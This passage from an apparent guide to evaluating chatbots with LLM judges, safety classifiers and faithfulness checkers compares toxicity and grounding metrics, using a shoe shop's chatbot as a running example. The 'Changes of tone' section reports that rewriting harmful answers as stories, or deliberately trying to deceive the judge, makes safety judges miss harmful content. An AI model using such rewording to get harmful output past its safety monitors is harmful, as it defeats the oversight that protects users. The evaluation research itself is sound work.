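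| Method | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older ratio, maximum of 0.5 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Pass |
| Current ratio, default minimum of 0.5 | 19/20 = 0.95 | Pass |
| Current ratio in strict mode | 0 | Fail |
| One verdict on the whole reply | Toxic | Fail |

With the default threshold, eleven of the 20 opinions would have to be toxic before the reply failed. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would catch this reply but not one with a single slur among 30 opinions, which scores 0.967. Only a threshold of 1, which strict mode enforces, treats one slur the same way in short and long replies. The ratio can also miss a slur if the judge doesn't list the sentence containing it as an opinion.

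DeepEval suggests lowering the threshold when the metric flags blunt but fair feedback, so that one flagged opinion doesn't fail a mostly harmless reply. That would also let more real slurs through. It is better to add the blunt remark to the policy as an acceptable example. The list of opinions is still useful for finding the offending sentence in a reply that was judged as a whole and failed.

Because the formula was reversed, a shop that upgraded the software but kept an old alert for scores above 0.5 would receive alerts about clean replies and none about the worst ones. In one of DeepEval's newer modes, the decision model Jev reads the whole reply and judges whether it is free of attacks, mockery, hate, dismissiveness and threats, and how toxic it is overall. The first answer counts twice as much as the second. If Jev gave values of 0.05 and 0.35 to the reply with the slur, its score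 would be (2 × 0.05 + 0.35) ÷ 3 = 0.15, compared with 0.95 under the ratio. Both scores are called "Toxicity", so a report should state the version and mode along with the score.

### Trained classifiers

An evaluator can also use a moderation classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to recognise unwanted content. Some classifiers are language models that generate a verdict as text, so they are not clearly distinct from judges. The main difference is that training fixes most of a classifier's policy, while a judge, at least in principle, gets its policy from the prompt.

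| Classifier | Result | Status in December 2026 | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Safe or unsafe, with the categories violated | Available for download | Policy of 14 fixed categories |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 (IBM) | Yes or no for a chosen criterion | Current release | English only |
| Perspective API (Jigsaw) | Toxicity score | Closes after 31 December 2026 | No new users since February |

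The model card for Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race, religion or disability. None of the model's 14 categories covers ordinary rudeness, so if the shop's chatbot called a customer an idiot, Llama Guard could correctly pass the reply under its own policy. On Meta's internal tests of model outputs, the classifier caught 69% of violations in English and wrongly flagged 11% of acceptable outputs. In seven other languages, it caught 43% on average and wrongly flagged 3%. These figures are averages over many categories, from violent crime to elections, so the shop can't use them to judge how well Llama Guard detects hate.

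Granite Guardian is closer to a judge. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* page presents version 4.1, and the family's documentation lists separate criteria for profanity, social bias, violence and general harm. Users can also write their own criteria, though IBM warns that these need testing. A much smaller model in the family detects only hate, abuse and profanity, for uses where speed and cost matter most.

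For years, Perspective API was the standard way to measure toxicity in research. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) found 241 papers about it or using it, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and another 29 that used it to filter training data. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, will stop the service after 2026 and won't offer direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Anyone who has tracked a chatbot with Perspective will need to score a sample of replies with both Perspective and its replacement before the end of December to tell whether a jump in the January figures comes from the chatbot or from the new measure.

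A classifier is a reasonable choice when its policy matches the evaluator's and there is a lot of text to score. It should also be less likely than a general model to refuse to grade abusive text. A judge is more attractive when the policy has unusual rules, such as the shop's ban on sarcasm, provided the judge follows them.

### Why overt abuse suits a judge

If a chatbot writes "You're an idiot", nearly all the evidence for judging its toxicity is in the sentence, so the judge needs no reference document or knowledge of the customer. By contrast, whether financial advice such as "put your savings into this fund" is safe depends on the customer's circumstances, the local rules and any warnings the reply left out.

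*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of material. The study used 56 requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects, and 300 that asked for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o mini answered all 356. Google Translate then turned the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each answer: whether it refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of culture.

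A consistent judge should give the same verdict on an answer in all six languages. The table shows how well each judge's verdicts on the safety question agree across languages, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Judge | Violence and similar | Regulated advice and decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
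| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50 | Undefined |
| Command A | 0.37 | 0.09 |

Every judge with two alpha values was more consistent on the violent material. Command A had an alpha of only 0.09 despite a raw overlap of 98.7%, because it gave almost every answer the same label. GPT-4o mini judged its own answers and gave them all the same label, so alpha can't be calculated.

The judges also disagreed about regulated advice. On the safety question, alpha between judges was slightly below zero in every language, so they agreed no more than they would by chance. For the violent material, alpha ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French. Much of the disagreement about advice seems to be about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it at all, while the other judges were more permissive. The question "is the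 response safe?" is broad enough to allow both interpretations.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also read some of Gemini's verdicts on English and Hindi answers. Gemini was better at recognising suitable content than at detecting omissions. It passed an English answer that lacked a warning but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking one. Overt abuse doesn't pose this problem, because the judge has to detect content that is present in the text.

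The study probably makes judges look somewhat better on violent material than they would be on real abuse. GPT-4o mini mostly refused the violent requests or replied with standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easier to recognise than a threat. The study also had no human labels, so its figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Some of the inconsistency may come from translation errors or the judges' default temperature settings.

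### Hostility without hostile words

DeepEval's page demonstrates its metric on a remark that Sarah "always meant well" but that "you couldn't help but sigh when she volunteered for a project". The remark contains no insult, but Sarah would probably dislike reading it. In other cases the text alone isn't enough to show whether a message is harmful. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message to a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". It is alarming from an unknown adult but innocent from an older sister planning a surprise present, so a judge that doesn't know who sent it can only guess whether it is harmful.

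Sabadin and colleagues tested how well automated systems separate harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. They used HateCheck, a public set of hateful and harmless test sentences, and its versions in ten other languages. The hateful sentences in this test contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones included neutral mentions of minority groups, ordinary swearing and replies that quoted hate to condemn it. The researchers tested five open systems: a keyword list, a toxicity classifier and three "guard" models, which are language models trained for moderation. The table gives results for the two larger guard models in four of the eleven languages.

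| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

PolyGuard missed almost no implicit hate in English, but it also flagged three in five harmless sentences. Changing its threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. Sabadin and colleagues therefore calculated how often a system gives a hateful sentence a higher score than a harmless one. A system that guesses would get 50%. PolyGuard reached 87% in English and Qwen3Guard 8B reached 84%. Individual native speakers reached 99%, measured by their average accuracy on the two kinds of sentence. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language,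 the system did reliably worse than the native speakers.

The guard models were used outside their intended task of screening requests to chatbots, and none received a rubric about hate speech. A strong general judge with a good rubric might do better. All three authors have ties to a company that develops the kind of moderation system they favour, although they tested none of its products. Sabadin and colleagues also cite *RTP-LX*, a 2025 study in which general language models acting as judges in 28 languages had difficulty with microaggressions and other harm that depends on context.

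A judge's score can depend more on which group a sentence names than on what the sentence says about that group. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with sentences that differ only in the group they name. A model gave probabilities of implicit hate of 0.88 for the version about Black people, 0.82 for immigrants and 0.69 for white people. Ren and colleagues then instructed the model to ignore the group and assess the rest of the sentence, and the three values moved to between 0.71 and 0.73. However, they also instructed it to keep the values within 0.02 of one another, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the model understood the sentences any better. Swapping the group names is still an easy way to find the problem.

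### Dialect and reclaimed words

Systems that rely on vocabulary can label some harmless speech as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues review the research, most of which concerns classifiers older than today's judges. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Drag queens can use mock insults to show solidarity, and another study found that a popular toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts.

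Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves in a friendly or defiant way, cause similar errors. HateCheck tested four models in 2021, and they correctly classified only about 18 to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it. The smallest guard model in the 2026 test, Qwen3Guard 0.6B, still flagged 52% of harmless reclaimed slurs and about 65% of replies that quoted or referred to hate to oppose it.

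Comparing a judge with human labels may not reveal dialect bias, because the labels can contain it too. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its probable dialect. If annotators don't have that information, a judge that repeats their mistakes will agree closely with their labels.

For the shoe shop, the risk is small if the judge scores only the chatbot's replies, which are unlikely to contain reclaimed slurs. The risk grows if the shop also uses the judge to screen customers' messages. A rule about reclaimed words may help, but the judge usually can't reliably tell whether the writer belongs to the group that reclaimed the word. People from the communities concerned should label some of the test cases.

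### Languages with less training data

Sabadin and colleagues found that larger guard models outperformed the small one mainly in the languages it already handled best. Averaged over nine of the eleven languages, the share of correct rankings rose from 65% with Qwen3Guard 0.6B to 81% with the 8B version. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin script it stayed at 54%. Native speakers scored 86% in Arabic and 92% in Latin-script Hindi, so the sentences weren't unusually obscure. Arabic and Hindi are also far from the worst-served languages, and many people write Hindi in Latin script online.

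Romanised Hindi had the lowest rate of false alarms for both guard models in the table above, but also the highest rate of missed hate. An evaluator who looked only at false alarms would conclude that the systems treated Hindi speakers best.

*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports a more encouraging result for a general judge. GPT-4o sorted model outputs in 12 South Asian languages into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and 18 bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the annotators was about 0.64, close to the 0.67 among the annotators themselves. But many of the outputs were refusals or plainly harmless answers, which are easier to sort than coded hate. A single score across all four labels can also hide poor detection of unsafe outputs, which matter most to a safety check.

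### Changes of tone

A judge can also miss a harmful answer because of the way it is written. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as formal news and as stories. New human labels matched the original ones 99 to 100% of the time, so the rewriting hardly changed whether an answer was harmful. Four open safety judges then assessed each version.

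Bullet points made little difference, but stories led three of the four judges to miss more harmful answers. The false negative rate rose from 0.12 to 0.36 for the HarmBench judge, from 0.50 to 0.70 for ShieldGemma and from 0.02 to 0.12 for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers than before, but it flagged more acceptable ones. The largest increase amounts to 12 more misses out of 50 harmful answers, so its exact size is uncertain. The four judges are also small, specialised models that predate the current generation, and they were asked to recognise harmful answers in general, of which abuse is only one kind.

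Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a related weakness in general models. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each piece of regulated advice in ten ways, for example more formally, more cautiously or with the conclusion first. On the safety question, alpha across the versions ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Claude Haiku 4.5. A toxicity test set should therefore include insults in a formal or cheerful tone as well as angry ones. Deliberate attempts to deceive a judge are a more serious threat. In the study by Eiras and colleagues, such attempts led some judges to pass every harmful answer.

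### When the policy differs from the judge's training

The main argument for using a judge instead of a classifier is that a judge can follow a custom policy. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* with 13 judges, ten of them general models and three safety classifiers. Their basic policy had five categories of harm, including violence and hate, and took severity into account. For example, a neutral statement that women have historically faced discrimination touches on hate but counts as safe.

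They then changed the policy in two ways. Under the first version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the second, stricter version, any mention of any of the five categories was unsafe, even a question about where to find help for self-harm. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts. The judges changed about 5% on average, and their accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

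Leaving out the policy changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 compared with the basic version. A judge can therefore agree well with people under a conventional policy without using the policy in its prompt. Ordinary tests of agreement won't reveal this, because most use policies close to the ones developers train their models on.

Two further experiments help explain the result. In the first, Alloula and colleagues used an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied it correctly, so they could follow unfamiliar instructions. However, the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, misjudged 15 to 45% of requests that were harmful by normal standards but had nothing to do with sport. In the second experiment, the prompt kept the two changed policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and never mentioned safety. The judges then changed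 their verdicts more than twice as often, though still not as often as they should have. The words "safe" and "unsafe" seem to trigger a boundary learned in training, which competes with the one in the written policy.

Judges applied new facts more easily than new rules. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 English requests that used slang or referred to events from after July 2024, which would not have been in most of the judges' training data. A short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised F1 by 0.06 on average, and an irrelevant explanation did no noticeable harm. GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. A small glossary of new insults and coded terms is probably worth including in a toxicity prompt.

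*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports rather different results for judges that check whether the recorded actions of AI agents comply with a policy. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, almost always in the expected direction, so these judges clearly used the policy. But rewriting the policy without changing its meaning affected the verdicts about as strongly. The results of the two studies may differ partly because this one loosened a whole policy for agents, while the other redrew one category for chat requests. Neither study gives an evaluator much reason to assume that a judge will apply a custom rule as written.

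Training may make a judge's performance more stable across rubrics. In *Reliable to Expressive*, Lim, Choi and Kim trained a 12-billion-parameter judge first on a fixed rubric and then on increasingly varied ones. It scored between 94.12% and 94.88% under three different rubrics. Performance was less stable when the varied rubrics were mixed in from the start. However, all three scores used the same human labels, so a judge that ignored the rubric would also have been stable. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the judge can handle changes in wording than that it can apply a new policy.

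The shop can test its unusual ban on sarcasm by running the judge twice on a few dozen sarcastic replies that contain no rude words, once with the ban in the prompt and once with an explicit rule that sarcasm is acceptable. If the verdicts barely change, the judge isn't applying the ban. The shop could then try neutral labels or a separate yes/no question about sarcasm, and if those don't work, another model.

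## Scoring faithfulness to a source

A faithfulness judge decides how far the supplied context supports the claims in an answer. Whether a refund document mentions free postage is a narrower question than whether the shop should ban sarcasm, a policy reasonable people could disagree about, and the judge has the document in its prompt. Evaluators mostly use this check on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Researchers often call unsupported content a "hallucination". Some also use "faithfulness" for whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, which is a separate subject.

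### The calculation

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, described a procedure with two prompts. The first gives the judge the question and the answer and asks it to turn each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. The second gives it the context and the statements, and asks for a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the context supports each one. The score is a claim ratio with support as the test:

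F = |V| ÷ |S|

Here |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge considers supported.

Suppose the shoe shop's policy reads, "Customers can return shoes within 30 days for a full refund. We pay the return postage." A customer asks what happens if the shoes don't fit. The chatbot replies, "You can return them within 30 days for a full refund. Return postage is free. You can also swap them for another size."

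| Claim | What the policy says | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The customer can return the shoes within 30 days | The same | Supported |
| The refund is full | The same | Supported |
| Return postage is free | The shop pays it | Supported |
| The customer can swap the shoes for another size | Nothing | Not supported |

Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. The same answer can get quite different scores if the judge or the rule changes.

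| Change | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| The judge treats the deadline and the full refund as one claim | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| The judge splits the last claim into "swaps are possible" and "other sizes are available" | 3/5 | 0.60 |
| "Not mentioned" counts as supported | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| The judge accepts the swap because most shoe shops allow it | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| One unsupported claim fails the whole answer | Fail | 0 |

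With a pass mark of 0.7, the answer passes or fails depending on how the judge splits it. An evaluator who tracks the score over time should therefore keep the splitting prompt and the judge model fixed.

How a metric treats claims that the context doesn't mention matters even more. A claim can lack support because the context contradicts it or because the context doesn't cover it, and some metrics penalise only contradictions. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) ran a medical question-answering system on 250 questions and scored it with DeepEval's faithfulness metric. The system averaged between 0.89 and 0.90 with retrieved documents, depending on the search method, and 0.978 with none. Bal and Puhan explain that an empty context leaves nothing to contradict. Under the rule of Es and colleagues, the same answers should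 have scored close to 0. A shop should find out which rule its software applies, and treat a missing document as an error instead of scoring the answer.

A judge that fills gaps from its own knowledge is harder to spot because its verdicts look sensible. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with a judge prompt that forbids world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial". The shop can test for the problem by changing the period in its policy document to something unusual, such as 17 days, and leaving the chatbot's answer at 30. A judge that still accepts the answer isn't relying on the document.

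### Evidence the judge can see

The main strength of this check is that the judge only has to compare two texts. It doesn't need to know whether the shop really pays for postage, and a person who doubts the verdict can make the same comparison. The prompt by Jacovi and colleagues makes this easier by requiring the judge to copy out the passage that supports or contradicts each sentence. Software can then confirm that the passage occurs in the document, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones.

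Early results were encouraging. Es and colleagues took 50 Wikipedia pages and, for each, had ChatGPT answer a question once with the page and once without it. Their metric and human annotators picked the same answer as the more faithful in 95% of pairs. Agreement with the annotators was 72% when ChatGPT scored each answer from 0 to 10, and 54% when it chose the better answer directly. But an answer written without the source is usually easy to tell from one written with it. A real chatbot is more likely to get one detail wrong in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

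### Trained entailment checkers

Checking every claim separately can take a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words, each containing 26 to 41 facts. Comparing each fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. An alternative to a large general model is a small one trained only to recognise entailment, which means that if the document is true, the claim must be true.

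The best of the original MiniCheck models has 770 million parameters. It takes a document and a sentence and returns a score, and the sentence counts as supported if the score is above 0.5. If there are several documents, the sentence counts as supported when at least one supports it. The model labels a claim unsupported whether the document contradicts it or doesn't mention it.

Training data was hard to find because real errors are expensive to label, so the developers had GPT-4 write artificial examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one sentence gave a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. Trained on about 14,000 artificial examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment collection, MiniCheck matched GPT-4's accuracy across ten datasets at about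 one four-hundredth of the cost. It did not need to split sentences into separate claims first.

An interview about airlines shows why the training focused on combining sentences. One speaker said that some airlines consider both weather and labour problems out of their control. Another replied, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A machine-written summary reported that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is wrong about the weather, but a checker can only discover this by reading the two remarks together.

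Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, offers a similar checker called the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, or HHEM. The open version has only 110 million parameters. Vectara uses HHEM to publicly rank more than 130 language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material.

Checkers like these take little enough compute to run on every answer, but their output doesn't include reasons and, like that of toxicity classifiers, their standard is fixed in training. A shop that wanted to allow harmless additions, such as "that's about a month", would need a judge with a rubric.

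### Grading the whole answer

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, scores more strictly, counting a whole answer as inaccurate if it contains one unsupported claim. Each of its 1,719 tasks gives the model a request, a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and an instruction to use only that document. Several judges read each answer. Each judge's score for a model is the percentage of answers the judge accepts, and the final score is the average over the judges.

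This rule suits cases where one false promise does real damage. If the shop's chatbot offers a swap that the shop doesn't allow, three other correct statements won't help the customer. But the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of claims. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will reject about 26% of fully supported answers with ten claims.

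Jacovi and colleagues used three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the judges were also among the models being ranked. On average, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher than other models' answers. Averaging the scores of judges from different companies reduces the effect of this preference, but not the effect of mistakes the judges share.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches on four sets of human-labelled summaries. It reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 50% for a judge that guesses. The general models in the table used Es and colleagues' prompt to judge separate claims and a FACTS prompt to judge whole summaries.

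| Model | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| o3-mini | Undisclosed | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 73.0% | 76.6% |

Splitting the text greatly helped the small Llama model, while the strongest models did better with the whole summary. Perhaps a large model can keep track of many claims at once and benefits from seeing each in context. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so splitting may not explain the whole gap. The best average in the full comparison was only 77.4%, from GPT-4o with another whole-summary prompt. HHEM did well for its size. Most of the researchers worked at Vectara, which developed HHEM, but the results do not favor it overall.

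A team choosing among these methods could reasonably run a trained checker on all its answers and use a stronger judge only for those the checker flags. This saves money, but errors the checker misses never reach the judge, so the team should also send the judge a random sample of the answers that passed.

### Results against human labels

One of the four sets, FaithBench (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), was deliberately hard. Its creators chose summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and people labelled 660 of them. The best detector, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Tamber and colleagues found that o3-mini reached 68.8% with the FACTS prompt on a later selection that left out borderline cases.

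Their method, FaithJudge, adds other summaries of the same article to the judge's prompt, with notes by people on what is wrong in each. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy to 84.0%. The improvement is large, but the method requires people to have already annotated other answers based on the same document. That is practical for a fixed test set, such as 50 standard questions about the shop's refund policy, but not for live questions about new documents.

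Two other tests used longer material. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version of FACTS Grounding, which uses GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers based on retrieved documents, and tested judges on part of it. The table shows the results of these tests and of FaithJudge. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 score for finding supported answers and the F1 score for finding unsupported ones.

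| Material | Judge | Result | Unsupported answers missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithBench, 599 clear cases | o3-mini with annotated examples | Balanced accuracy 84.0% | 19% |
| FACTS, 402 answers (January 2025) | GPT-4o | Macro-F1 69.7% | 32% |
| FACTS, 402 answers (January 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Macro-F1 70.2% | 45% |
| FACTS, 402 answers (January 2025) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Macro-F1 71.5% | 56% |
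| FACTS, 320 answers (December 2025) | GPT-5 | Macro-F1 65.2% | 32% |
| FACTS, 320 answers (December 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Macro-F1 65.3% | 51% |
| TRIVIA+ | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | F1 69.4% | 18% |

The miss rates for December 2025 are derived from the published precision and recall, which imply that 68 of the 320 answers were unsupported. GPT-5 passed 22 of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35, though their macro-F1 scores are almost identical. But GPT-5 raised more false alarms, rejecting 69 of the 252 supported answers, compared with 42 for Gemini. On TRIVIA+, about four in ten of the judge's flags were false alarms.

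Plain accuracy would have been a poor guide to choosing a judge here. In the December test, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 80.9%, but missed 58 of the 68 unsupported answers. Its macro-F1 was 56.9%, compared with 71.5% in January, so the December answers were probably harder and scores from the two tests aren't directly comparable.

The prompt also greatly affected the results. In January, Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each judge. GPT-4o missed 32% of unsupported answers with the best prompt and 98% with the worst. Telling it to double-check its findings lowered the share it missed to 18%, but it then rejected 39% of the supported answers.

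Most of these judges are now old, and newer ones may well miss less. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) compared several recent models with human labels on 540 examples used to tune the prompt and 108 set aside. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the human labels on both sets, but it cost too much to run on the whole study, so the researchers used Kimi K3. Many companies will face the same choice, and a published result for the best judge is weak evidence of how well a cheaper one will score their traffic.

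Scores also depend on how the test errors were produced. In HaluEval, an older collection, a model wrote false answers on request. Chen and colleagues trained a small model on these answers, and it reached an F1 of 0.996. The same kind of model, trained and tested on errors that models had made naturally, reached only 0.663 on TRIVIA+ and 0.671 on RAGTruth, another collection of answers from retrieved documents. A vendor's high score may therefore come from tests on planted errors, so buyers have reason to ask how the errors were produced.

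Labels from another language model can mislead in a similar way. Chen and colleagues tested a judge with worked examples in its prompt, and its F1 was 0.929 against a language model's labels but 0.692 against human labels.

### How good the human labels are

People find this task difficult as well. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six votes for each sentence. In the first round of labelling for FaithBench, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) was as low as 0 in places. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, it was 0.748 for the two clearest categories.

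Some apparent errors by judges are errors in the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported content in two collections of news summaries. On the smaller collection, with 235 summaries, the models agreed with the original labels 86% and 88% of the time. Two of the researchers then reviewed the 41 summaries on which the models and the label did not all agree. Both models disagreed with the label on 21 of these, and the reviewers ultimately sided with the models on 15. Among 100 disputed summaries from the larger collection, SummEval, both models disagreed with the label on 63, and the reviewers sided with the models on 55.

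These numbers probably overstate how often the models were right. The reviewers could see each model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and nobody reviewed the summaries on which both models agreed with the label. If the reviewers couldn't settle a case, the models' own verdicts counted as votes. Even so, it seems clear that a judge can't reach 100% on these collections without copying human mistakes.

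*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used four language models to find suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and five of its authors then checked the reasoning by hand. Each example took them about four minutes, because the documents were long or the reasoning had several steps. At that rate, labelling 200 of the shop's harder answers once would take roughly 13 hours.

### High scores for bad answers

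An answer that repeats a mistake in its source can still score well on faithfulness. Suppose the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but the search software still retrieves the old policy. A chatbot that promises 60 days will get a perfect score. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that an answer can be faithful to an incorrect context. The judge can't detect the error unless its prompt also includes the new policy. The shop needs to make someone responsible for checking separately that its documents are current.

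A true statement can also be unfaithful. If a passage states that water has a smell, Bao and colleagues count "water is odorless" as unfaithful. They labelled additions to the source "benign" when readers would accept or welcome them, and "questionable" when people might reasonably disagree about whether the source supported them. FaithJudge passed 50 of 84 benign summaries and flagged the other 34, so a judge may handle these cases unpredictably. The rubric should therefore specify how to score them. A shop might allow general knowledge about shoe sizes but require support from the source for every statement about money, deadlines or customers' rights.

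The formula does not detect omissions, because it counts only what the answer contains. Suppose the policy adds that refunds take up to 14 days. The chatbot's answer about returns would still score 0.75 without mentioning this, even if the customer needed the money the next day. Omitted conditions are harder to score, because judges may disagree about them. If the policy excludes worn shoes, a strict judge could reject the claim that the customer can return the shoes within 30 days, while a lenient one would find that sentence in the policy and accept it. To detect omissions, the evaluator has to list the points that an answer must include and have the judge check for each one.

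Some claims need several steps to check. If the order record shows that the customer received the shoes on 3 May and the policy allows 30 days from delivery, "you have until 2 June" is correct, but the judge has to combine the two documents and do the arithmetic because neither contains that date. MiniCheck's basic method would struggle here because it assumes that a single document can support each claim. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that needed mathematics or complex reasoning from FACTS, so a good result on that benchmark is no evidence that a judge can check dates, totals or percentages. Ordinary code is safer for checking a calculated date.

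Judges also make more errors on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 was 0.712 for contexts under 1,000 characters and 0.722 for those between 1,000 and 5,000, but 0.621 for longer ones. The trained model's F1 fell much further, from 0.725 to 0.504. Five thousand characters is about two pages of text, and many company policies are longer. Giving the judge only the relevant passages would leave it less to read, but if the software that selects them misses the passage that supports a claim, the judge will reject a correct answer. The evaluator could instead have the judge search the full document again before it confirms a rejection.

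An answer can also score well by avoiding the question. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and a model that replies, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The reply is faithful to the financial report but useless. Tamber and colleagues point out that a model can score just as well by copying the source. If an answer makes no claims, its score depends on how the software handles that case.

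FACTS guards against evasion by asking the judges separately whether each answer addresses the request. In the first version, an answer was disqualified only when all three judges agreed that it didn't. Disqualification lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. In Bal and Puhan's medical test, answers written without documents had the highest faithfulness, but their average relevancy was 0.287, compared with at least 0.658 for answers written with documents. Faithfulness scores should therefore always be reported alongside relevancy scores.

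### When support depends on interpretation

The sources so far have been policies or reports, which are written to be taken literally, unlike conversation. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied eight interviews with mathematics teachers, divided into 712 excerpts. Five language models each wrote one sentence about every excerpt, stating what the speaker was trying to express rather than merely repeating the words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged all 3,560 sentences with ready-made metrics from Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running AI models. One was faithfulness, which Bedrock defines as staying grounded in the context without unsupported information.

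People rated 60 of the sentences, chosen to cover short and long excerpts, both speakers and all five models. Three trained raters scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for accuracy, nuance and coherence. The table shows three sentences whose average human rating differed sharply from the judge's faithfulness score, with the judge's score converted to the same 1-to-5 scale. Han and colleagues shortened the texts.

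| Excerpt | Model's interpretation | People | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot" | The interviewer is astonished | 4.89 | 2.00 |
| "Because it gave me a negative, and then some support" | An unreliable system caused frustration | 4.22 | 2.00 |
| "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" | The speaker talks about extensive experience as an educator | 2.22 | 5.00 |

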